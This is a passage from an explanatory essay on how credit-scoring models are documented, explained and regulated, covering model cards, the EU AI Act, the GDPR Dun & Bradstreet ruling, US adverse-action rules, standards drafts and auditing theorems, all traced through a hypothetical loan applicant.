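| Factors | Relevant: age, sex, postcode, self-employment. Evaluated: age, sex, postcode |
| Metrics | Approval rate and default rate, at a threshold of 0 |
| Evaluation data | 5,000 later applications, with repayment records for those approved |
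| Training data | 40,000 past loans; no outcomes for refused applicants |
| Quantitative analyses | Approval rate of 39% in the riskier half of postcodes and 61% in the other half; no results for age and postcode combined |
| Ethical considerations | Postcode may stand in for ethnicity, which the bank does not record |
| Caveats and recommendations | Not tested on self-employed applicants; check again if average incomes shift |

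The surrogate and the letters hid the gap between 39% and 61%, which the bank could report just as easily for a neural network. An auditor with access to the applications and the model could recompute it in an afternoon. However, the format lets developers omit some information. Mitchell and colleagues accept that a developer may be unable to describe the training data in detail, and they do not require anyone to reveal proprietary information.

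Several groups have tried to make cards stricter. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) matches the entries to EU rules and moves the data into a separate card. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) follows technical standards in using "must" for obligations and "should" for recommendations. It requires a model card to have an open licence but only recommends that the card cover intended uses, evaluation and risks. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that affected people would use cards to seek remedies, but *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) relays a concern that cards suit practitioners and regulators better. Anna's card, for example, would contain nothing about her own application.

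*System cards* cover the model and everything around it. For the bank, that would include the rule that turns scores into decisions, the staff who can override it and the software that writes the letters. AI companies also use the name for the reports they publish with new models. Their contents are less settled than those of model cards. *AI Data Development* (2025) offers a scorecard for one system card framework. The scorecard awards 1 point if a dataset's purpose is clearly stated, 0 if it is vague and −1 if it is missing. Such scores make documents comparable, but they reward clear statements even if they are false.

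The explanation method also needs documentation, because Anna's reasons changed so much with the comparison group. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) proposes a sheet for each method that covers its function, operation, usability, safety and validation. The sheet would state, for example, whether the method assumes independent inputs, who should be able to understand the result, and whether the reader may interpret it causally. Sokol and Flach point out that an implementation can lose properties that the method has in theory, so the sheet should specify whether it describes the method or the implementation.

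All these documents describe a system in general. An *event log* records what the system did on a particular occasion, usually automatically. A useful entry would contain Anna's inputs, the model version, the time, the score, the threshold, the decision, any change by staff and the letter she received. To reproduce her explanation, an auditor would also need the settings of the explanation method: the background sample for SHAP, or the neighbourhood width and random seed for LIME. The bank should store her income in euros, along with the mean and standard deviation it used to standardise it that day. If the bank recalculates those every month and keeps only the standardised value, an entry of −1 could later be read as a different income from the 30,000 euros Anna declared.

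## Laws and court rulings that require explanations

Anna's bank could produce any of these explanations, but it will mostly produce the ones the law requires. Legal texts are good evidence of what societies want from explanations, though not of whether anyone gets it. The table lists the main duties a lender like hers would face in the European Union (EU) or the United States.

| Duty | Who must explain | To whom | Kind of explanation |
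|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 11 | Provider | Authorities and assessors | Documentary |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Provider | Deployer and its staff | Documentary, with help in reading single outputs |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer | Affected person | Local |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 15 | Whoever controls the personal data | Affected person | Local, perhaps counterfactual |
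| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Lender | Affected person | Local |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Lender | Affected person | Local |

None of these laws prescribes a method such as LIME or SHAP, so the bank usually chooses how to compute and word the explanation.

### The AI Act: a file for authorities and instructions for users

Many of the duties in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, apply to high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are used for a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring. Others are high-risk because they are part of products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

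Article 11 requires the provider of a high-risk system to write technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. A bank that builds a model for its own use is both the provider and the deployer. Annex IV lists the required contents, which resemble a model card and a datasheet combined. The documentation must cover the system's purpose and general logic, the main design choices and the assumptions behind them, the origin of the training data, and the tests for accuracy and potentially discriminatory effects. Someone responsible must date and sign the test reports.

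Anna has no right under Article 11 to see this file, which is for public authorities and, for some systems, independent assessors. Both can also look at more than the file. As Górski notes in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (2026), Article 74(13) lets the authorities that supervise the market obtain a system's source code, but only when tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents have proved insufficient.

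Articles 13 and 14 are for the people who work with the system. Under Article 13, a system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output, and its instructions must cover its purpose, accuracy, known risks and limits. "Where applicable", the instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. This wording leaves it unclear whether a system with no such ability breaks the rule. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, interpret its output correctly and override it. A loan officer at Anna's bank would need to know what a score of −4.5 means and that nobody tested the model on self-employed applicants, and would need the authority to lend to Anna despite her score.

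Of these articles, only Article 86 gives Anna herself a right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision, even if a human made the decision with the system's help. But the right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. Górski concludes that it therefore doesn't apply to credit scoring, which the Consumer Credit Directive covers. No such directive covers rejected job applicants, so they are more likely to need Article 86.

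Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The regulation is dated 8 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), it came into force three days after its publication on 24 July, less than a week before the first of the old deadlines. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service last updated in October 2026, gives the adoption date as 29 May, but this can't be right, since the regulation records a Parliament vote on 16 June and a Council decision on 29 June.

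The date when Article 86 takes effect is less clear. According to its recitals, which explain its purpose, the regulation postpones only the first three sections of the Act's third chapter. These contain Articles 11, 13 and 14 but not Article 86, so the general date of 2 August 2026 seems to apply to it. But the right in Article 86 concerns high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the first of the postponed sections. Until a court settles this, a rejected job applicant cannot be sure of having the right before December 2027.

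If a type of system is lawfully in use before the rules start, it can stay in use without new obligations until its design changes significantly. Suppose the bank launches its model in November 2027 and refits it every month. The recitals do not make clear whether new weights in the same formula count as a significant design change, and an auditor would have to decide that before knowing whether the bank needs an Article 11 file.

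The regulation does help with one gap in the bank's model card, which left open whether postcode stands in for ethnicity. In exceptional cases and under strict safeguards, the original Act let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. The amendments extend this permission to deployers and to other AI systems.

### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

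The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation, partly because only a recital mentions explanations. National courts tended to interpret the right narrowly. Górski reports that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in 2023 that a company only has to disclose aggregate weights, which apply across all cases, and that the Austrian Federal Administrative Court took a similar view. Under these rulings, Anna would learn that income and debt count twice as much as postcode risk, but not how each factor affected her own score.

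The leading case on this right began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a phone contract for 10 euros a month because of an automated assessment of her creditworthiness by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court found in a final decision that Dun & Bradstreet had infringed the GDPR by not giving her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment, or at least by not adequately justifying its failure to do so. The court that had to enforce this decision did not know what the firm had to disclose, so it asked the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, which ruled on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22.

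Dun & Bradstreet still had a duty to explain, even though it had not itself refused CK a contract. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the Court of Justice had held that an outside agency's score can itself count as an automated decision if the business receiving the score "draws strongly" on it.

*Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, summarises the Court's answer. The firm must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that lets the person understand which of her personal data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because an algorithm is neither concise nor intelligible to most people. Even the short formula at Anna's bank would mislead her unless someone told her that it measures income in standard deviations. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to give a counterfactual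 explanation, which tells the person to what extent different data would have led to a different result, but did not require one.

A counterfactual alone would probably not satisfy the Court. Anna is entitled to know which of her data the bank used, but the letter telling her that she needed an income of 52,500 euros did not mention her postcode. A better letter might read: "We used your income, debt and postcode. Compared with the average applicant, your income and your debt each lowered your score by 2 points and your postcode lowered it by half a point. With an income of 52,500 euros and the same debt and postcode, you would have received the loan."

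The word "actually" makes faithfulness a legal requirement, because a plausible account that does not match the computation describes a different procedure. Compliance is also hard to prove, since Anna cannot tell from the letter whether those numbers are right.

Austrian law generally excluded access where it would compromise a company's trade secrets. The datenschutz notizen blog post *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* identifies the provision as section 4(6) of the Austrian data protection act. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that considers the information secret must give it to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the customer may see. If Anna's bank claimed secrecy, the authority would receive the material withheld from Anna and could compare it with her letter.

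The Court of Justice interpreted the law and left the Austrian court to decide CK's dispute. Its interpretation also binds other national courts that face a similar issue. The Amsterdam and Austrian rulings that Górski describes are hard to reconcile with that interpretation, because aggregate weights do not show someone how a company used her own data.

For loans, the Consumer Credit Directive applies more widely than the right CK relied on, which concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. A loan officer's final approval might be enough to avoid that right. Article 18(8) of the directive applies when assessing a borrower's creditworthiness "involves" automated processing of personal data. The borrower can then obtain a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. Górski objects that "logic"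 could mean anything from a statement that the bank used AI to a full set of formulas. If courts interpret the directive in line with the GDPR, as the similar wording suggests they should, the Dun & Bradstreet ruling excludes both extremes.

### Reasons for refusal in American credit law

For decades, American lenders have had to give reasons when they refuse credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending, and Regulation B, which implements it, gives lenders 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of their decision. Rejected applicants are entitled to the specific, principal reasons. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from America's Credit Unions, explains to lenders that telling applicants they failed to reach a qualifying score is not sufficient.

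The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, issues the official interpretation of these rules, *Comment for 1002.9*. The comment allows notices to give very little detail. A lender can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short, and it need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Anna's notice could consist of the words "income" and "debt". No fixed number of reasons is required, but the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help.

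The interpretation is much stricter about accuracy. The reasons must be factors that the lender actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. It must also disclose a reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if she may not see how it relates to creditworthiness.

Whether a factor was a principal reason can depend on the comparison group, though, and the interpretation accepts both of the groups that gave Anna different Shapley values: all applicants, and those who only just passed. It also allows any other method with substantially similar results. Suppose Anna applies again from the same address with an income of 40,000 euros and a debt of 8,000, both exactly average. Her score is now −0.5, so the bank refuses her. Compared with all applicants, only her postcode counts against her, so her notice lists postcode. The applicants who only just passed had incomes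 averaging half a standard deviation more than hers. Compared with them, her income lowers her score by a full point, while her debt and postcode raise it, so her notice lists income. Both notices follow an accepted method, so a bank that would rather not mention postcodes can choose the second comparison, and an auditor who reads only the notices will find nothing wrong.

The CFPB later applied these rules to machine learning. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that a lender may not use a complex algorithm that leaves it unable to give specific and accurate reasons. In a second circular in 2023, the bureau told lenders that they may not tick reasons on its sample forms if those reasons are inaccurate, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB revisits adverse action notice requirements when using artificial intelligence* (2023).

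The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. It said in its Federal Register notice (2025) that it now wanted to issue guidance only when necessary and when doing so reduced the burden on companies, that it was cutting back enforcement, and that nobody had a strong claim to rely on non-binding documents. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final". Both circulars are on the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* list.

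Withdrawing the circulars had a limited effect on lenders' duties, because the circulars only interpreted the law. The Act, Regulation B and the interpretation about factors actually scored remain in place. But the bureau announced that it would give low priority to enforcement against companies that depart from the withdrawn guidance, so a lender that gives inaccurate reasons is less likely to face action from the bureau. Private lawsuits are still possible, and NCLC (2025), a consumer law organisation, has published advice on how lawyers can continue to use the withdrawn documents in court.

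A change to Regulation B in 2026 may matter more to someone like Anna. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, the CFPB now holds that the Act does not authorise disparate impact claims, which concern practices that appear neutral but disproportionately harm a protected group. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, and its three major changes do not affect the notices, so if Anna were in the United States, she would still receive her reasons. But the gap in approval rates between postcodes, shown in the bank's model card, would be much less useful to her, even if she could show that postcode was a proxy for ethnicity.

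Other American authorities still worry about proxies. In November 2026, the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies in lending decisions (PYMNTS, *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny*, 2026). Colorado has chosen a different remedy and will require banks, from 1 January 2027, to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show people all the data that the AI used to turn them down, and let them correct errors (Crosman, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, 2026). The state's rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026). A list of data doesn't show which items mattered most. But Anna's list would have to include her postcode, which a counterfactual letter or a lawful federal notice could leave out, though she might overlook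 it among hundreds of inputs.

### Explaining the model or justifying the decision

Lawyers disagree about which kind of reason the law should require when an applicant is refused. It could require an explanation of the model, which states what made it give the applicant a low score, or a justification of the decision, which states why it is right to refuse the applicant.

Górski argues for justification by comparison with judges. A judge has to set out the facts, the applicable rules and an argument that connects them, but isn't expected to describe her mood or which neurons fired. If she relied on an expert, she can't just write that the expert decided the matter, and Górski argues that a bank should not be able to justify a decision just by citing a credit-scoring system either. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, opaque risk-assessment tools contributed to discrimination against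 families, while officials relied on the results because the computer had produced them. A list of feature attributions would not necessarily have helped those families, who needed someone to defend the decisions.

Górski also doubts that customers can use technical explanations. A model may give income half the weight overall while an applicant's credit history decides her case, so aggregate figures can confuse her. In studies that Górski cites, people who received the output of LIME, SHAP and similar methods were unsure how to interpret it. The participants were lawyers, some working on tax law, so the studies are weak evidence about borrowers, but borrowers are unlikely to find the output much easier. EU guidance on automated decisions also supports Górski's view. Under that guidance, companies should explain why they consider the categories of data pertinent and why a profile is relevant,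 and a feature attribution can't show either.

Conversely, a justification can be reasonable but have nothing to do with how the decision was made. When Anna applied the second time, the bank could have written that an average income leaves too little margin for another loan. A cautious lender might believe that, and a court might accept it. But the model approves people with exactly her income and debt if they live in a postcode of average or lower risk, so she was refused because of her address.

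The comparison with judges also fails here, because nobody can rerun a judge's decision with one fact changed, while an auditor with access to the bank's model can rerun Anna's application with a different postcode in seconds. People have to rely on a judge's published reasons, but accepting a justification alone for a model's decision would mean giving up an available check. Eric Loomis's case in Wisconsin is an example. American courts accepted the secrecy of COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, because there was a separate rationale for the decision, so Loomis had reasons for his sentence but could not examine the tool.

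The wording of the law mostly favours explaining how a decision was made over justifying it. The Court of Justice requires disclosure of the principles "actually applied", and the American rules require disclosure of the factors "actually scored". Requiring a lender to disclose that it used the age of a car, even if its relevance is obscure, makes much more sense as a way to reveal what the lender is doing than as a way to justify a refusal.

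Górski argues for a broad right to explanation that includes technical explanations alongside a legal justification. The disagreement is therefore about how much of the model's working a bank may keep to itself once it has given good reasons. Where the bank's interests conflict with the applicant's, the bank should be allowed to withhold very little, because she needs the explanation before she can demand the justification. The Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to assess borrowers on their income, expenses and "other financial and economic circumstances", as far as these are necessary and proportionate. If Anna knew that the model used her postcode, she could argue that her neighbours' repayment record is not one of her circumstances, and the bank would then have to defend its use of postcodes.

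## Technical standards: turning a duty to explain into testable requirements

Article 86 of the AI Act requires "clear and meaningful explanations". A judge can read one refusal letter, hear both sides and decide whether it was clear. A certifier has to reach a view on thousands of letters, many of which the bank has not written yet, and another certifier ought to reach the same view. For that, somebody has to settle four things that the law leaves open:

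- the object, which could be the model, the software that computes the reasons, or the letter itself;
- a property that the object must have, in terms that someone can measure;
- a test that measures it;
- a threshold for passing or, where there is nothing to measure, a record that must exist.

Article 86 requires deployers to explain the "main elements of the decision". The article may not cover loans, but a standard for any kind of refusal would have to define the phrase. It could define a main element as an input that makes up at least 10% of the sum of the absolute Shapley values. Compared with all applicants, Anna's values were −2 for income, −2 for debt and −0.5 for postcode. Postcode makes up 11% of the total, so the bank's letter would have to mention it. With a threshold of 15%, the bank could leave it out. Compared with the applicants who only just passed, postcode makes up 2%,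 so the bank could leave it out under either threshold. The people who write the standard would therefore decide whether Anna is told about her postcode, and they may well do so without considering postcodes.

The test needs as much care as the definition. Suppose the pass mark is again 98 correct letters in a random sample of 100. A bank that gets 5% of its letters wrong would pass about 12% of the time, while one that gets 2% wrong would fail about a third of the time. A larger sample makes both mistakes rarer but the audit more expensive.

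### Guidance, vocabulary and graded levels

In standards, "shall" marks what an organisation must do to conform, while "should" or "can" marks advice. An auditor can therefore fail a bank only for not meeting a "shall" requirement.

ISO/IEC TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025), a technical specification published in September 2025, is the international text that deals most directly with explanation, but it contains little that an auditor can test a system against. Its stated scope is to describe approaches and give guidance on when they apply. It covers the objectives of ten kinds of stakeholder, including auditors and "AI subjects" such as Anna, then describes a long list of methods and sorts them by properties such as scope, depth and the expertise a reader needs. According to the introduction, organisations that have to comply with regulation can use the list, but they have to get the requirements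 themselves from somewhere else.

The definitions in TS 6254 are still useful, and its definition of an explanation bears on the dispute about explaining a model and justifying a decision. An explanation expresses either a rationale or a justification in a form humans can understand. A rationale for a single decision identifies causes that affected it. A justification is information sufficient to choose that decision, without any assumption about what caused it. If the bank told Anna that an average income leaves too little margin for another loan, this could count as an explanation under the specification even though her postcode had decided the matter. It would not satisfy the Court of Justice, which requires the principles "actually applied". A contract for "explanations as defined in ISO/IEC TS 6254" therefore requires less than the law does.

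The specification also defines *behavioural accuracy*, which is how closely the outcomes an explanation leads to match the system's decisions. This is close to measurable. The simple surrogate that compares only income and debt would score 89% on it, even though it leaves out postcode. ISO/IEC also accept that an explanation for an end user can favour comprehension over faithfulness to the system's inner workings. That is sensible for a letter to Anna, but an auditor could not rely on such a letter.

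ISO/IEC 12792, on transparency, does for documents roughly what TS 6254 does for methods. It provides a taxonomy that names and defines the information an organisation might disclose about a system, its model and its data. The parties to a contract that requires "transparency" can use it to name the items they want, but the law or the contract still has to determine which items are compulsory.

In the United States, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, set out principles for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement institute. An explainable system should

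- supply evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes (*explanation*);
- make them understandable to the people they are for (*meaningful*);
- reflect correctly how it produced the output (*explanation accuracy*);
- operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when sufficiently confident (*knowledge limits*).

A system can meet the explanation principle with wrong reasons, since the principle sets no standard of quality. A separate principle covers accuracy, but Phillips and colleagues note that researchers were still developing measures of explanation accuracy, although measures of decision accuracy were long established. They also allow accuracy measures to vary by audience, because a short explanation for a layperson will omit detail that an expert needs. A bank cannot pass or fail the principles, because Phillips and colleagues see them as a roadmap for future measurement.

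The principle on knowledge limits would be the easiest to turn into a test. Nobody checked the bank's model on self-employed applicants, so a tester could submit 100 of their applications and require the system to refer every one to a loan officer without a score. The tester would not need a theory of explanation, and the test would work equally well on a neural network.

IEEE 7001-2021, a standard for autonomous systems from the engineers' association IEEE, is the most ambitious of these texts because it grades transparency, with separate levels for each group it lists. A system can reach a high level for one group and a low level for another. For users, a low level involves little more than an accessible manual. At higher levels, the system can explain on request what it has just done, or what it would do in a given situation. An assessor can test this by requesting an explanation and checking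 whether one appears, but the test doesn't establish whether the explanation is true. Somebody also has to decide which level a loan system should reach.

| Text | What it fixes | What is still missing | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Definitions, and a catalogue of methods | A required property, a test and a threshold | Guidance |
| ISO/IEC 12792 | Names and meanings for items of information | A rule on which items are compulsory | Shared vocabulary |
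| NIST IR 8312 | Four properties | Tests and thresholds | Principles |
| IEEE 7001-2021 | Levels of transparency for each group | The level a given system must reach | Requirements for each level |

### The European drafts

European standards can have more legal force. Once the European Commission cites a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider who follows it is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the AI Act. The Commission has asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write such standards. The areas listed in its *General FAQ* include logging, transparency for users (the organisations that deploy a system), human oversight, accuracy and robustness. None of the listed areas covers the explanation that an affected person can demand under Article 86.

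According to the European Parliament's timeline, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, then extended it to August 2025, and CEN and CENELEC missed both dates. By October 2026 they had produced one harmonised standard, EN 18286, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents as the first in support of the Act. They adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, when the Official Journal published the Commission's decision on it, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation. EN 18286 sets requirements for a provider's quality management system, meaning how the provider organises and checks its own work. The presumption of conformity it gives does not cover the quality of an explanation.

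The text that comes closest to explanations is prEN 18229, an "AI trustworthiness framework" ("prEN" marks a draft). The drafting committee has rearranged it more than once. An earlier plan on Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, had logging, transparency and human oversight together in Part 1. In ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), an entry by the Serbian standards institute from March 2026, Part 3 still combined transparency with human oversight. Now each subject has its own part:

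- Part 1, logging. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* went to enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies and others comment on a draft, on 28 May 2026. The listed publication date is 30 May 2027.
- Part 2, transparency. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives its scope, and a newer list from Portail Qualité has it as under development. It is unclear whether it has reached enquiry.
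- Part 3, human oversight. The German version, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), came out on 7 August, and the public could comment on it until 7 October.

Part 2 would be the natural place to specify what a loan officer must learn about a score of −4.5, so the uncertainty about its progress matters more here than any delay to the other two parts.

The logging draft shows what a testable requirement looks like. The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life cycle, and an assessor can check this by submitting an application and looking for its log entry. The provider must also choose a level of traceability that suits the hazards it has identified. If a hazard could cause irreversible harm, for example, the provider must keep logs long enough for someone to identify and attribute the harm. The draft counts interference with fundamental rights as harm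 even when the person is unaware of it, so a discriminatory refusal would count even if Anna never recognised it as discriminatory.

But the draft defines traceability, for the purposes of the Act, as the ability of an authority or the provider to verify from the logs that the system was operating as the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. Anna would need much more than that to check her letter. The draft has separate clauses for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, which cover the input data and the people who review results, among other things. For a credit model, the provider works out which events to log, partly from a risk analysis under another standard that is also still a draft. A bank could therefore prove from its log that version 2 of the model scored a personal loan application at 10:42, but the log might not contain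 the comparison group behind the reasons in the letter.

CEN and CENELEC have also shortened the procedure. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a decision that lets a draft with a positive result at enquiry skip the formal vote, with the committee dealing with the comments in the next version. The two bodies call this exceptional and temporary. If Part 1 takes this route, any gap in the logging rules that a consumer group spotted this summer may remain in the published standard until the next version.

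Such a group may also find it hard to learn who wrote the rules. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, complained that the standards bodies did not have to disclose who was working on the standards, did not publish minutes, and did not represent interests evenly (Law Society of Ireland, *EU’s AI standards process faces probe*). The European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry into the Commission's role in September 2025. Among other things, she asked whether the Commission had the expertise to review the substance of the standards, and whether it would consider replacing deficient ones with its own "common specifications".

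*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), European Ombudsman Anjinho's decision of 25 November 2026, found no maladministration. It concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and that standards go through a meaningful review of substance before the Commission approves them. Anjinho still encouraged the Commission to press the bodies for more transparent procedures, and made a series of suggestions. The Ombudsman's announcement two days later was titled *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

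The finding clears the Commission, but the reason for the complaint remains. The choice between a 10% and a 15% threshold looks technical, and a committee could make it in an afternoon with a few lenders present. Someone in Anna's position can look up how her representatives in Parliament voted on Article 86, but without minutes of the committee's meeting she could not find out who had argued for 15%. She would also have to pay to read the drafts, and DIN charges at least 105.20 euros for the one on human oversight.

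### Scoring explanation methods against the Act

Until a standard exists, an employer choosing an explanation method for Article 86 has little guidance. Sovrano and colleagues offer a stopgap. The team's lawyer identified the properties each article requires, and the team rated ten methods on those properties from 1 to 5. On their reading, Article 86 requires explanations to be short and stable, and to include all relevant inputs and no irrelevant ones. It partly requires them to resist manipulation, and it does not require them to cover all of the model's reasoning.

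Each demand has a weight λ, which is 1 if the demand is mandatory, 0.75 if it is preferable and 0.5 if it is partial. The demands fall into three categories (faithfulness, robustness and complexity), and a method's score in each is

Σ (λ × rating) / (5 × Σ λ)

The overall score is the average of the categories. For example, DiCE, a program that searches for several different counterfactuals, has ratings of 1 for stability and 4 for resisting manipulation, so its robustness score is (1 × 1 + 0.5 × 4) / (5 × 1.5) = 0.4. For Article 86, the complexity category measures only sparsity, which is how few things the explanation mentions. The table adds Anchors, which finds short if-then rules for a prediction, and LIME. Sovrano and colleagues print only the top three methods in each ranking, but the other figures can be calculated from their ratings.

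| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Sparsity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.7 | 0.33 | 1.0 | 0.68 |
| DiCE | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.40 |

SHAP scores higher than DiCE overall only because of stability, where SHAP has a 4 and DiCE has a 1. SHAP's lead in faithfulness exactly cancels DiCE's lead in sparsity, and both have a 4 for resisting manipulation, so the two would tie at 0.80 if DiCE also had a 4 for stability. An employer who concluded from these scores that SHAP suits Article 86 better than counterfactuals do would be relying entirely on the difference in stability.

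DiCE has such a low rating because its search starts at random and can give different answers on different runs. A bank can make the runs repeatable by storing the random seed. For a linear model like Anna's, the bank doesn't need a random search, since simple algebra gives the income of 52,500 euros every time. The paper defines stability as similar cases getting similar explanations, but it justifies SHAP's rating of 4 on the grounds that the values are usually stable "for a fixed model and input", which is a weaker property.

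SHAP's perfect score of 1.0 for faithfulness applies only to exact values. According to the paper, approximations can be less faithful. The score also doesn't depend on the comparison group, so exact SHAP could score 1.0 whether the notice for Anna's second refusal lists postcode or income.

All these scores are based on ratings the researchers made by revising ChatGPT's first draft. They changed every one of its estimates, though those estimates may still have influenced the final ratings. The bigger weakness is that they did not run any of the methods on a model, so a score with two decimal places depends on a judgement between, say, a 3 and a 4. The rankings held when the researchers changed the legal weights by up to 0.2, but they did not test changes to the ratings. If SHAP lost one point on each of its four faithfulness and robustness ratings for Article 86, it would score 0.67 and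 fall just behind Anchors.

Averaging also gives a method 0.2 for a rating of 1, which means that it does not exhibit the property, and lets it make up for having no stability by being brief. If the Act makes both properties mandatory, as Sovrano and colleagues read it, a method without stability should fail. A standard would set a minimum for each property. The paper leaves such minimums for legal and technical teams to agree on, and it states that its scores do not prove compliance. Its list of what each article requires will probably stay useful longer than the ranking, because a committee could start from that list and replace the ratings with tests.

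The technical documentation in Annex IV has to describe the whole system before it goes on the market, so before scoring, the scheme removes methods that explain single outputs afterwards, including LIME, Anchors and DiCE. SHAP stays because analysts can combine its local values into a global summary, and it scores highest, at 0.76. Excluding a single counterfactual letter makes sense, but counterfactuals in bulk can describe a whole model, just as combined SHAP values can. Ustun and colleagues audited whole credit models by computing what each applicant would have to change. A standard that copied this filter would rule out a good way of auditing a model.

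### Why records are easier to standardise than faithfulness

The logging draft already contains requirements that an assessor could check, but none of these texts sets a pass mark for faithfulness. Slow committee work is only part of the reason. A requirement to keep a record applies in much the same way to a formula with three inputs and a neural network with hundreds. An inspector can check whether the entry is in the file, and two inspectors will rarely disagree.

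Faithfulness has no such common test. Measuring it requires comparing the explanation with the true reasons for the output. Anyone can calculate those reasons for Anna's model after agreeing on a comparison group, but nobody has an independent list of them for a large network, which is why people wanted an explanation method. Researchers can test methods on artificial models whose workings they know, but a method that does well there may do badly on the bank's model. The right threshold also depends on the reader. An applicant may be well served by an explanation that leaves out small contributions, while an auditor looking for proxies may need to see them.

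Standards bodies tend to begin with documentation, logs and management procedures, and companies can already have their AI management systems certified under ISO/IEC 42001. However, people may mistake complete documentation for accurate documentation. A model card with every section filled in can still contain the wrong approval rate for the riskier postcodes.

A committee that cannot agree on how to measure faithfulness could still let others measure it by requiring the bank to log, with every refusal, whatever someone would need to rerun the explanation. An inspector could check for the entries in minutes, and an expert could use them years later to find out whether Anna's letter was true.

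## Mathematical results on what explanations tell an auditor

An expert with the bank's log and a copy of its model could rerun Anna's explanation and check her letter. Many auditors have less access. A bank that regards its model as a trade secret may only let them submit invented applications and see the decision and explanation for each. Since 2022, several groups have proved theorems about how much an auditor can learn from such access.

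### Finding out whether postcode matters

*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) considers an auditor who cannot see the model but knows its type, such as a linear model or a decision tree. She picks an input, receives the model's output and an explanation, and either asks again or stops. When she stops, she must say whether the output depends on a particular feature, such as postcode. The provider answers truthfully, and both sides have agreed on the explanation method beforehand.

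To make this precise, take two applications that are identical except for the postcode. The pair is *responsive* if the bank approves one and refuses the other. An auditor meets the guarantee for two chosen numbers, ε and δ, if

- she answers yes with probability at least 1 − δ whenever more than a share ε of all pairs are responsive;
- she always answers no when no pair is responsive.

If the share lies between 0 and ε, she may answer either way. Her *query complexity* is the number of inputs she submits before she stops.

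The simplest audit needs no explanations. The auditor draws pairs at random and answers yes as soon as she finds a responsive one. If a share ε of pairs are responsive, the chance that none of n random pairs is responsive is (1 − ε)ⁿ, so she needs about (1/ε) × log(1/δ) pairs to bring that chance down to δ. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is about 300 pairs, or 600 applications. If the three inputs at Anna's bank are independent and normally distributed, about 15% of pairs are responsive, and the auditor would find one after seven pairs on average. She needs all 300 only to conclude that postcode doesn't matter, and she could still have missed an effect on fewer than 1% of pairs.

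Explanations can reduce this number, but how much depends on the kind of explanation.

| Explanation | Type of model | Queries needed in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
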